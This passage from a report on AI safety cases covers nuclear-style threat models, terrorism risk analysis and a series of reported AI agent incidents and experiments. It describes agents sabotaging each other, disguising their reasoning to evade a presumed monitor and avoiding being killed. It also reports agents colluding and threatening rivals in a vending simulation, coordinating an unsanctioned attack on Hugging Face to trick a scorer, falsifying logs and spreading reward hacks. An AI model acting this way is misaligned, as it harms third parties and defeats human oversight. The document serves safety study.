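The claim that the model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment also needs regular review. Part of the evidence is that language models did not seem able to fake good behavior reliably enough to survive safety testing, as Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025. A developer would have to show this again for each new model.

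### The attacker a nuclear plant must withstand

Developers who write their own threat model can choose an adversary that is easy to defend against. Operators of American nuclear plants have less freedom, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the attackers their plants must be able to repel. This description, called the design basis threat, has been part of NRC regulations since 1979.

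The sabotage rule in eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, part of the US government's online code of regulations, describes attackers who have military skills, are willing to kill or be killed, and know which equipment to destroy. They may attack in several groups from different directions, with automatic weapons and explosives, and someone inside the plant may disable the alarms for them. The rule also covers vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyber attacks. The published text does not give the number of attackers.

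The rule covers attacks by land, water and the internet but not by air, as World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported. Another regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, does not require plants to have special protection against an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The state is responsible for defending against such enemies.

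The misuse safety case also excludes stronger actors, but by claiming that the assistant raises risk above the threshold only by helping novices. It supports this claim with expert judgment about the model's capabilities. That may be reasonable for a model that knows less than a trained specialist, but as models improve, they may become useful to specialists too, which would make the claim false. The safety case does not specify who is responsible for a group with $300,000 and two experienced scientists. A developer could write a separate safety case for such groups or explicitly leave them to the police and intelligence services, but leaving them to those services works only if the services have agreed to it.

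The nuclear rule also requires the plant's operator to assume that an attack happens and show that the guards would stop it. Somebody still has to decide which attackers are credible enough to include, but the operator can't strengthen its case by arguing that attacks are rare. In the misuse case, by contrast, halving the estimated number of attempts halves the estimated risk.

### Mock attacks

The NRC tests plants with force-on-force exercises, in which a trained team stages an attack with blank-firing weapons and laser equipment. It inspects each plant this way every three years, according to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. Before 2001, the attackers often included the plant's own guards, which made the tests inconsistent. The NRC later set training standards for the attackers and required a clear separation between them and the plant's guards.

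An NRC staff paper from early 2026 describes the procedure. Inspectors spend a week at the plant looking for weak points and designing scenarios. The attackers then rehearse for two weeks, during which the operator can object that a scenario is unrealistic or exceeds the design basis threat. In the exercise, the defenders fail if the attackers destroy or disable every item in a selected set of safety equipment. According to the paper, these exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors could not easily have seen in the written security plans.

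Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed to stop the attackers, even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman, a critic of the NRC at the Union of Concerned Scientists, puts the recent failure rate at 5–10% of plants a year. NRC figures for 2023 are consistent with this. Across 18 inspections, the defenders won 33 of 35 exercises and lost one, and the other had no clear result.

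In April 2026, the commissioners gave plants a larger role in designing the scenarios. After the current three-year cycle, plants will run the exercises themselves and the NRC will only observe, according to Safford's *Staff Requirements* (2026). The NRC will still inspect the exercises, but the revised inspection program needs about half the resources, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). The industry had proposed a similar arrangement before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Lyman writes that it left too many opportunities to bias the exercises in favor of the defenders. The same objection applies to the developer in the misuse safety case, which also hires, pays and supervises its own red team.

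NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would keep the design basis threat but drop the requirement for at least ten armed responders. Plants would have to prevent a release of radiation above set limits, rather than serious damage to the reactor core. Lyman argues that attackers could then cause a meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 without the NRC counting it as sabotage. The plant would be making a weaker claim about what it can prevent against an equally strong adversary.

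### Attackers who do their own research

Some analysts do estimate the probability of attacks. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended calculating terrorism risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the damage it would do. Engineers use similar calculations for equipment failures and earthquakes.

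Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can react to the analysis. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns the ranking. If the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work, the third becomes the most likely attack and the ranking is wrong.

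Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, the attacker's plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has not prepared for it. The defender can reduce the death toll to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both.

B looks like the obvious choice for the attacker, so the defender might spend everything on B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, and the attacker then switches to A, for which the defender has not prepared. The expected deaths follow from Brown and Cox's figures:

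| Defense | Attacker can't check B | Attacker can check B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The defender's best choice depends on what the attacker can find out, which the original 30% and 60% don't reveal.

Records of past attacks can also mislead. In another of their invented examples, attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%. Yet B worked about twice as often as A for both elite attackers (91% against 50%) and ordinary ones (10% against 5%). A had the better overall record only because almost all the elite attackers had chosen it. Strengthening the protection against A would push the elite attackers towards B, where they would do more damage. A developer's logs of jailbreak attempts could mislead in the same way if the most skilled users have so far concentrated on one kind of request.

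In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox respond to a letter from their critics. To the objection that intelligence analysts already take into account what terrorists know, they reply that analysts can't take into account knowledge they don't have themselves. To the objection that toy examples prove little about real risk analysis, they reply that a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are correct, but a counterexample doesn't show how often probability estimates lead to bad decisions in practice.

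An attacker's decision can depend on what it believes about the defenses. According to Lyman, al Qaeda considered crashing a plane into a nuclear plant near New York in 2001, and decided against it partly because it mistakenly believed the airspace was protected. An analyst who knew only the plant's actual defenses would have had no reason to expect that decision.

### How far the objection reaches

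The misuse model makes several assumptions of the kind that Brown and Cox criticize. It fixes the number of attempts a year, treats them as independent, and assumes that a universal jailbreak does not lead more people to try. If news of a jailbreak tripled the number of attempts in the invented example, successes would rise from 200 to 600 a year. People may also persist longer when they can see they are making progress.

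Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. The developer could, for example, replace each estimate with a range. If there are 1,000 to 3,000 attempts a year, and 20 to 60 people in every 1,000 would persist for 100 days, there would be 20 to 180 successes a year with working safeguards. The safety case then has to show that 180 is acceptable. Brown and Cox themselves recommend a similar approach, choosing the defense with the smallest expected loss under the worst probabilities that the attacker's possible knowledge allows.

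Probabilities are also easier to defend for a thousand separate novices than for one terrorist group. Novices differ in patience, and a distribution can describe those differences fairly well, provided the safety case deals separately with the jailbreaks they share. The terrorist group has one plan and one level of patience, and the developer knows neither, so it makes more sense to assume a fixed attacker, as the nuclear rule does.

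An attacker's research can even help the defender. If the attacker in Brown and Cox's example can check both plans, there is a 28% chance that neither will work, and then no attack takes place. A developer might similarly discourage some novices by publishing how long its red team took to succeed, provided the report doesn't reveal which methods worked.

Too much caution also has a downside. If society could accept 100 successes a year and the true number is 20, a developer who plans for 180 will withhold or restrict an assistant that was safe enough to release. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations can amount to "crying wolf", and they leave to future work how to make evaluations reliable with less caution.

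## Agents on a shared server: when hostility is assumed

An AI agent that overestimates the hostility of the agents around it may attack them. The AI company Anthropic found this in an experiment it published in August 2026, although nobody had told any of the agents to harm the others. This mistake can do more direct harm than that of a developer who overestimates the people trying to misuse an assistant and needlessly withholds it.

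### Three agents, three languages

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same model had to port the same Python program, each to a different language, such as Rust or TypeScript. The agents worked from separate machines on a program stored on a fourth, and at the start they did not know about each other. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions* lists the six models: Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview.

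The program could not end up in three languages at once, so every agent soon found others undoing its work. Agents running on all six models quickly concluded that somebody was obstructing them on purpose, whereas a person might have suspected that a colleague had received different instructions. The agents shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the server and disguised their own work to protect it. Their methods became more aggressive as the conflict went on.

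An agent that wrongly assumes hostility can create evidence that seems to confirm its assumption. Here, the reactive assumption was correct at the start, because each agent was only pursuing its own task. But the agents acted on the adversarial assumption, and the first attack made that assumption look right because the victim really was being sabotaged.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed on a way to resolve the conflict. The rest never settled. Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce 98% of the time, while most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 runs ended by force or never settled. In many of the successful runs, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions, removed their malicious code, left written apologies and asked a human to step in.

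The 98% is encouraging, but it measures only how the runs ended. In some of them, a Mythos 5 agent first won by force and later gave the others their access back. If the program had been a live service, customers might have lost access in the meantime. The experiment is good evidence that Mythos 5 agents eventually make peace with each other. A safety case would also need evidence that they leave each other's work alone, which this experiment does not provide. That would require the share of runs with any sabotage.

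A truce can also be bad for users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers dropped their assigned tasks. The Rust agent had looked for test criteria that would seem neutral to the others but favor Rust. A human might have chosen a different language, for example because the company's staff know only TypeScript.

All the partners were copies of the same model, so the result says little about a truce with another company's agent.

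### The same conflict by accident

Anthropic based the experiment on behavior it had seen in real use. It describes one such conflict in the Mythos 5 system card, the report on the model's tests released with it. A faulty setup sometimes started several Mythos 5 agents solving math problems in the same directory, where they shared files and a usage limit. Many of them killed other agents in the directory and tried to avoid being killed themselves.

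Some agents also wrongly guessed that they were being stopped by a safety filter that read their reasoning and reacted to certain keywords, so they decided to disguise their wording. This mistake matters because human overseers rely on being able to read an agent's reasoning, and these agents obscured theirs to escape an imagined adversary.

Such cases are probably rare, since Anthropic's monitoring found only one. But that one involved the same model that made peace in 98% of the experiment's runs, and it arose between agents that shared a directory but had no conflicting goals.

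### A lying scout and a lone dissenter

One obvious remedy is to make agents more trusting. Anthropic ran two other tests that show why this could backfire.

In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. Its only information came from four scripted scouts, who reported on overlapping parts of the world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. The agent could in principle catch the liar, because a false report would eventually contradict honest ones. At higher lying rates, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

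The second test rewarded the opposite tendency. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, and only one agent knew each fact that pointed to the right one. That agent had to speak up against the apparent consensus and be believed. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups of the other models in 17–36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed at sharing and weighing information, not at the final judgment.

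Suppose developers could set only one number, the probability $s$ that an agent sides with a lone source against several others. When the lone source is lying, the agent is right with probability $1-s$. When the lone source is correct, it is right with probability $s$. If the lone source is correct in a share $q$ of disagreements, the agent's overall accuracy is

$$qs + (1-q)(1-s).$$

With $q = 0.5$, accuracy is 50% at every value of $s$. With $q = 0.3$, accuracy peaks at 70% when $s = 0$, but the agent then ignores every honest dissenter. Changing $s$ only trades one kind of error for the other.

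To do better on both, the agent has to look at what the disagreement is about. The lying scout contradicted what other scouts had observed, while the dissenter contradicted only the others' conclusion, citing a fact none of them could have seen. An agent that distrusts the first kind of report and investigates the second could do well on both tests, and Mythos 5's results show that a model can. A clever liar would invent only facts that nobody else can check. The agent would then have to consider the source's record and what it stands to gain.

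People rely on institutions for much of their judgment about whom to trust. Anthropic's examples include courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and markets, where a trader who manipulates others loses reputation. An agent that meets a stranger online usually has no record of the stranger's past conduct to consult and no reputation of its own to lose.

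### Training an agent to expect adversaries

Developers can also train a model to resist hostile agents. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7, and the side effects appeared in Vending-Bench, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs. The model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, some of them fraudulent, and bargains with them by email. In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location.

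Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in the Arena after the training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, explains that the earlier training covered business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, and had inadvertently contributed to misconduct, including dishonesty. Anthropic therefore removed that training.

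Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less. The table shows the final balances at two settings for how much the model reasons.

| Model | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, with the training | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8, without it | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Anthropic attributes Opus 4.8's lower earnings to worse bargaining and to being fooled more easily by scammers. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and that in one run Opus 4.8 sent a supplier more than $9,000 for an overpriced membership. But some of the shortfall had nothing to do with trust, because Opus 4.8 also often left its machine mostly empty and charged too much for Coke.

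The two models differ in other ways, so how much of the change came from the training can't be determined from the scores alone. Anderson writes that the misconduct "disappeared" once Anthropic removed that training, which is a little too strong. Anthropic reports that when Andon Labs later tested Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, its rate of collusion for a given volume of email was more than double that of Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.8 must still have colluded sometimes.

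Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to propose price-fixing, which it had already described as unethical and illegal. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling the agents that only the most profitable would keep operating and that the others would be shut down. Fable 5 also reasoned at times that its actions could not hurt anyone because the customers were simulated, so it might behave better with real customers.

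General alignment tests can miss this kind of conduct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model got the company's best results so far on an automated audit of its behavior. Yet TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, so a model could succeed without cheating its customers. A developer who trains an agent to withstand adversaries should therefore also test how it treats honest customers, suppliers and competitors.

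### The threshold for hostility

How suspicious an agent should be depends on what its mistakes cost. Let $p$ be the probability that a counterparty is hostile. Let $C$ be the cost of needless conflict, which arises when the agent treats a friendly counterparty as hostile, and $L$ the loss from misplaced trust in a hostile one. If correct decisions cost nothing, trusting has an expected cost of $pL$, and treating the counterparty as hostile has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$. The agent should treat it as hostile when

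$$pL > (1-p)C, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

Suppose the packaging manufacturer buys everything from one supplier. Dropping an honest supplier would cost £20,000 in delays, and staying with a hostile one would cost £180,000. In thousands of pounds, $C = 20$ and $L = 180$, so the threshold is $20/200$, or 10%.

| Probability that the supplier is hostile | Expected cost of trusting it | Expected cost of dropping it |
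|---|---|---|
| 5% | £9,000 | £19,000 |
| 10% | £18,000 | £18,000 |
| 20% | £36,000 | £16,000 |

The manufacturer should drop this supplier if the chance that it is hostile is above one in ten, even if it is probably honest. On a shared server, wrongly assuming hostility may do more harm than wrongly assuming honesty. A backup can restore lost work in minutes, while a fight between agents can take the whole service down. With $C = 180$ and $L = 20$, an agent should treat another as hostile only if it is more than 90% sure.

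The agents in Anthropic's experiment probably went wrong in estimating $p$ as well. Suppose 1% of the agents on a server are hostile, and a hostile agent would shut down another's program 90% of the time. If an agent believes that friendly agents do this only 1% of the time, then a shutdown raises its estimate of hostility to

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 48\%.$$

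If an agent realizes that friendly agents may have conflicting instructions, and would then do the same thing half the time, it estimates only a 1.8% chance that the other agent is hostile. With a 10% threshold for fighting back, this agent asks what is going on, while an agent that saw the same thing but didn't consider conflicting instructions fights back.

### Hostile parties that look friendly

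The estimate is even less reliable when hostile parties know how to look friendly. Suppose 20% of new suppliers are hostile, and the manufacturer checks their references. Honest suppliers pass the check 95% of the time and hostile ones 20% of the time. The chance that a supplier who passes is hostile is 5%, below the 10% threshold. Then hostile suppliers learn to arrange good references and pass 90% of the time. The chance rises to 19%, but the manufacturer still estimates 5% from its records and keeps trusting suppliers who pass. The expected cost is about £34,000 per supplier instead of the £9,000 it has planned for.

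The attackers who reworded their prompt injections until a filter let them through did much the same thing. Imitation can also take longer. In the vending simulation, Fable 5 planned to become a competitor's wholesale supplier so that it could control the competitor's prices, which would have looked to the competitor like an ordinary business offer. A hostile supplier could likewise fill ten small orders perfectly to win a large one, and its record would be spotless until it cheated on that order.

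Evidence of friendliness is stronger when a hostile party would have to give up more to fake it. For example, years of honest trade are better evidence than a reference, because a fraudster would have to forgo fraud for years to build the same record.

### Precautions that harm nobody

Some precautions don't require a choice between trust and conflict, because an honest counterparty loses nothing by them. The manufacturer's payment limit is one example, since it applies to every supplier and doesn't imply that any of them is dishonest. If the limit costs £1,000 a year to run and cuts the possible loss from £180,000 to £60,000, it pays for itself when the chance of hostility is above $1/120$, or about 0.8%. The manufacturer therefore hardly needs to estimate that chance.

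The limit reduces $L$ to 60, which also raises the threshold for dropping a supplier from a 10% chance of hostility to 25%. A supplier who passes the reference check is now worth keeping whether that chance is 5% or 19%. The manufacturer no longer needs to know whether fraudsters have learned to fake references, at least until they make up a larger share of its suppliers.

The server's owner could have taken similar precautions by giving each agent its own copy of the program and preventing it from stopping the other agents' processes or changing their access. The agents' suspicions would then have done little damage, and a person could have compared the three versions and picked one. The agents also protected their work, but often by attacking whatever they saw as a threat, which does harm when the threat is imaginary.

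Safeguards outside the model can likewise make up for a model that is too trusting. Opus 4.8 was somewhat easier to fool with prompt injections than Opus 4.7, but Anthropic reports that its safeguards closed the gap in practice. In a later test with a web browser, Anthropic found that injections against Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% of attempts with them. These safeguards can be strict about suspicious text without making the model dishonest towards suppliers.

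Most precautions have some drawback. The payment limit can block honest suppliers, and separate copies of a program take time to merge. But these drawbacks are usually easy to measure in advance, unlike the probability that a stranger is hostile.

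## Copies of the same model: failures that are not independent

The agents in Anthropic's shared-server experiment fought each other, although they were copies of one model. Copies can also fail in the same way, which is a bigger problem for a safety case that relies on some copies to check the work of others.

### A worker and two checkers

The purchasing agent's payment limit sometimes blocks honest suppliers. Suppose the manufacturer starts to allow exceptions if two AI checkers approve them. Both checkers run on the same model as the agent. In tests, the agent accepts a bad offer in 1% of negotiations, and each checker would wrongly approve the offer in 1% of them.

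If these failures are independent, all three happen together with probability $0.01^3$, or once in a million negotiations. At 500 negotiations a year, that is once in 2,000 years.

Now suppose that half of each one's failures have a shared cause, such as a style of quotation that misleads the model wherever it runs. The cause strikes 0.5% of the time, and all three then fail. The rest of the time, each fails separately with a probability of about 0.5%, so the overall rate for each is still 1%. The chance that all three fail is

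$$0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.005^3 \approx 0.005,$$

which is once in 200 negotiations, or two or three times a year.

Testing the agent and the checkers separately gives a 1% failure rate in both cases, so it can't reveal the difference. Joint tests can, but they need many trials. If the true rate of joint failure is one in 200, there is still a 22% chance that 300 trials include none. Supporting a claim of one in a million would take about three million trials.

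Adding more copies doesn't help, because the shared cause affects them too. Replacing one checker with a different model helps a lot if the shared cause doesn't affect that model, even if it is a worse checker:

| Second checker | All three fail together |
|---|---|
| Another copy, fails 1% of the time | Once in 200 |
| Different model, fails 1% of the time | Once in 20,000 |
| Different model, fails 10% of the time | Once in 2,000 |

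The 0.5% estimate also holds only if nobody triggers the shared cause on purpose. A text that fools the agent will probably fool both copies, and a dishonest supplier who finds one can use it in every negotiation.

A safety case that multiplies the three failure rates assumes that other instances of the model either do their own jobs whatever the first instance does or catch its mistakes. It also assumes that the instances fail independently. Two incidents in July 2026 cast doubt on both assumptions.

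### The message board

That month, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Tens of thousands of agents ran in parallel. Each was supposed to work alone, without access to the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, describes an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents discovered that they could leave each other messages in a service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face and obtained some private data and code.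 Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a single unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. Many of them had tasks that may be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the attackers were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

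The agents also shared a false belief. After reading the benchmark's published paper, they thought the scorer would check how they got the flags, but OpenAI's version didn't. Agents had found a way to work out the flags without breaking into anything and could have submitted those flags for full marks, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

When the attack began, 533 agents were already established on the board, and over 90% of them joined in. But all 700 attackers made up at most a few percent of the agents OpenAI had launched. A checker chosen at random from the whole test would probably have stayed out of the attack, while one that had been reading the board would probably have joined. The 90% may overstate the board's influence because, as Anderson points out, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

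Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some refused to take part, and OpenAI quotes several of them. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

The agents' training may explain why so many started using the board so quickly. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool, and believes that this led them to improvise channels when the tool was missing. Agents had already left each other notes in the same software service during training in May. Copies share their weights, so when training rewards a few agents for a habit, every later copy can inherit it. OpenAI wiped the first board on July 6 while repairing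 the service, though its incident responders had not understood what the board was for. Agents that had trained during the earlier period built a new one within days, according to OpenAI's technical report.

### Which safeguards were off

OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work to measure the models' full abilities. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its public models or the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI's monitors, which read agents' reasoning, did not run on these tests. Anderson writes that OpenAI disabled its monitoring intentionally, but OpenAI does not confirm this in its own account.

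These omissions probably mattered a great deal. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its public setup could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight from the incident.

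Human oversight also failed. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, staff traced an alert to agents using the software service as a message board and advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI did not discover the July activity until July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

METR's investigation had to rely on a checker whose failures may have been correlated with those of the agents it was checking. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have. The analysis agents often adopted the perspective of the agents they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that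 an agent had been malicious and deceptive when it submitted harmful code under an innocent description.

The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. In about 7% of them, agents had falsified some recorded results of their own actions, in small experiments aimed at fooling the scorer. A safety case that cites an agent's logs therefore needs evidence that the agent could not alter them. METR's investigation did not cover how training produced the behavior, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

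### Test runs that helped later runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its own incident on July 28. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

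AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers. It also had no monitoring designed to follow the runs in real time. It has found no real-world harm, and it cannot yet say how likely such behavior is elsewhere or when the agents understood that their targets were real.

One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these. The rate of bad runs, 10 out of 122 or about 8%, is therefore hard to interpret, because some of these runs had help from earlier ones and were not independent trials. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity. Repeating the test with nothing left over from earlier runs might give a much lower rate, and a longer series might give a higher one.

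### How a cheat spreads

The incidents don't show how much the agents influenced each other, because the same agents might have misbehaved alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested for this influence in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six main models.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to suit them, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could therefore be honest and fail the test, or cheat and pass it. In most experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code. Vaid then changed what the record contained. These results are for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments:

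| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

Suppose three agents attempt the same problem in turn. If each cheats 7% of the time independently, all three cheat about once in 2,900 problems. But if the first cheats 7% of the time, and the others each cheat 94% of the time after seeing a cheat that was accepted, all three cheat about once in 16.

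In the last row of the table, the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. A likely reason is that agents could learn how to pass the test even from a rejected cheat. When an automatic label marked the cheat as rejected, most agents copied it. A safety case that relies on a reviewer therefore needs more than the reviewer's detection rate as evidence that cheating will stay contained. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record helps, which seems the obvious next step.

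Warnings from honest agents worked better, but only when they came early. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, cheating among the others rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings. Across these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

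On a second problem, however, none of the agents in the networks cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any of the experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The 94% figure therefore applies to one model on one kind of task. A developer would have to measure the rate again for its own model, using the kind of shared record the model will have in deployment.

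### Failing together without a plan

In some safety cases, developers argue that copies of a model won't act together against them because the model has no stable hidden goal. If it had one, its copies could behave well in tests and wait for a chance to act on it. The developers look for signs of this, find none, and conclude that coordinated failure is unlikely.

Anderson argues that this conclusion doesn't follow, because agents need not plot in advance to fail together. Copies that behave well in most settings may all misbehave in a particular one. The cause might be a message passed from agent to agent, or something in their shared surroundings, such as a file they all read. The agents on OpenAI's message board fit this description fairly well. They were trying to pass their tests, and many joined the attack because their peers already had.

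Evidence that a model has no stable hidden goal can be correct and still leave the safety case incomplete, because a shared trigger could make several copies fail together. This possibility is an undercutting defeater. To answer it, the developer needs evidence about what the agents share and how groups of them behave after one has gone wrong.

Anderson considers such failures less dangerous than a deliberate conspiracy. Conspirators could choose their moment and hide their intentions, but the agents in the OpenAI incident often stated theirs openly in their reasoning. METR also found few signs that they were trying to hide from humans. Monitors that read each agent's reasoning should therefore catch many of these failures, but they can miss harm that is spread across several agents. Anderson gives the example of a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group divided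 its work into harmless-looking pieces for separate copies of Claude.

Anderson says that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report acknowledges that models may misbehave only in certain contexts, and considers its assessment of present risk broadly reasonable. But Anderson argues that Anthropic underestimates very widespread correlated failures, and that many of its arguments will stop working as models improve. The evidence on this is mixed. Vaid's results show how quickly a group of agents can change its behavior, but the only Anthropic model in those experiments was also the only model that never cheated. In AISI's tests, however, most of the unsanctioned actions came from an Anthropic model.

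Developers can also test their oversight as if their own model were hostile, so that the result does not depend on the model's goals.

Anderson recommends that monitors run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family. This is sensible, but models from different developers may still not fail independently. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from different companies, and both took unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests. The manufacturer should give the agent and both checkers the same set of bad offers and count how often they fail on the same ones. It should also keep each checker from seeing the other's verdict, since one checker's approval could influence the other's. Until the manufacturer has enough of these results, it can cap the total value of exceptions, which limits the loss even if all three fail together.

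## Agents among unknown counterparties: official guidance of 2026

The manufacturer can test its purchasing agent and both checkers together because it controls all three. It doesn't control a supplier's agent, and it may know nothing about an agent that contacts it over the internet. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned Gradient Institute to study what organizations can do in each situation. The resulting report, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, came out in August 2026 and sorts deployments by who governs the other agents.

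### Three tiers of governance

| Tier | Who governs the other agents | Basis for trust | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | The same organization | It knows its own agents | Fixed formats for messages, a mix of models, a check of the final result against the user's request |
| Federated | Several organizations under agreed rules | The rules and whoever enforces them | Shared identity system, joint tests, cooling-off periods, dispute procedures |
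| Open | Nobody | Verification, or none | Narrow permissions, hostile testing, limits on spending and actions |

At the singular tier, the agents all work for one organization, and many failures are misunderstandings. In one example, an employee asks a chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in free text. The booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had been required to fill in a form, the booking agent would have stopped to ask about the blank field for the departure airport.

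The federated tier roughly matches the reactive assumption, because the other agents pursue their owners' interests within the rules. Agents that follow the rules can still do harm. Gradient Institute cites a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36% after stations adopted pricing algorithms, even though the algorithms could not communicate directly. Companies profit from this kind of collusion and have little reason to stop it themselves, so the shared rules have to require monitoring.

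An organization can also misjudge its tier. If it builds a customer-service agent to talk to people, and a customer sends an AI agent instead, the system now includes an agent that the organization doesn't govern.

The tiers help identify who can act on a risk, but they are less reliable for predicting how badly the other agents may behave. OpenAI's July test was at the singular tier because OpenAI ran every agent in it, yet about 700 of those agents attacked Hugging Face. A company whose own agents could do serious damage may need the adversarial assumption even at that tier.

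### Two ways to operate among strangers

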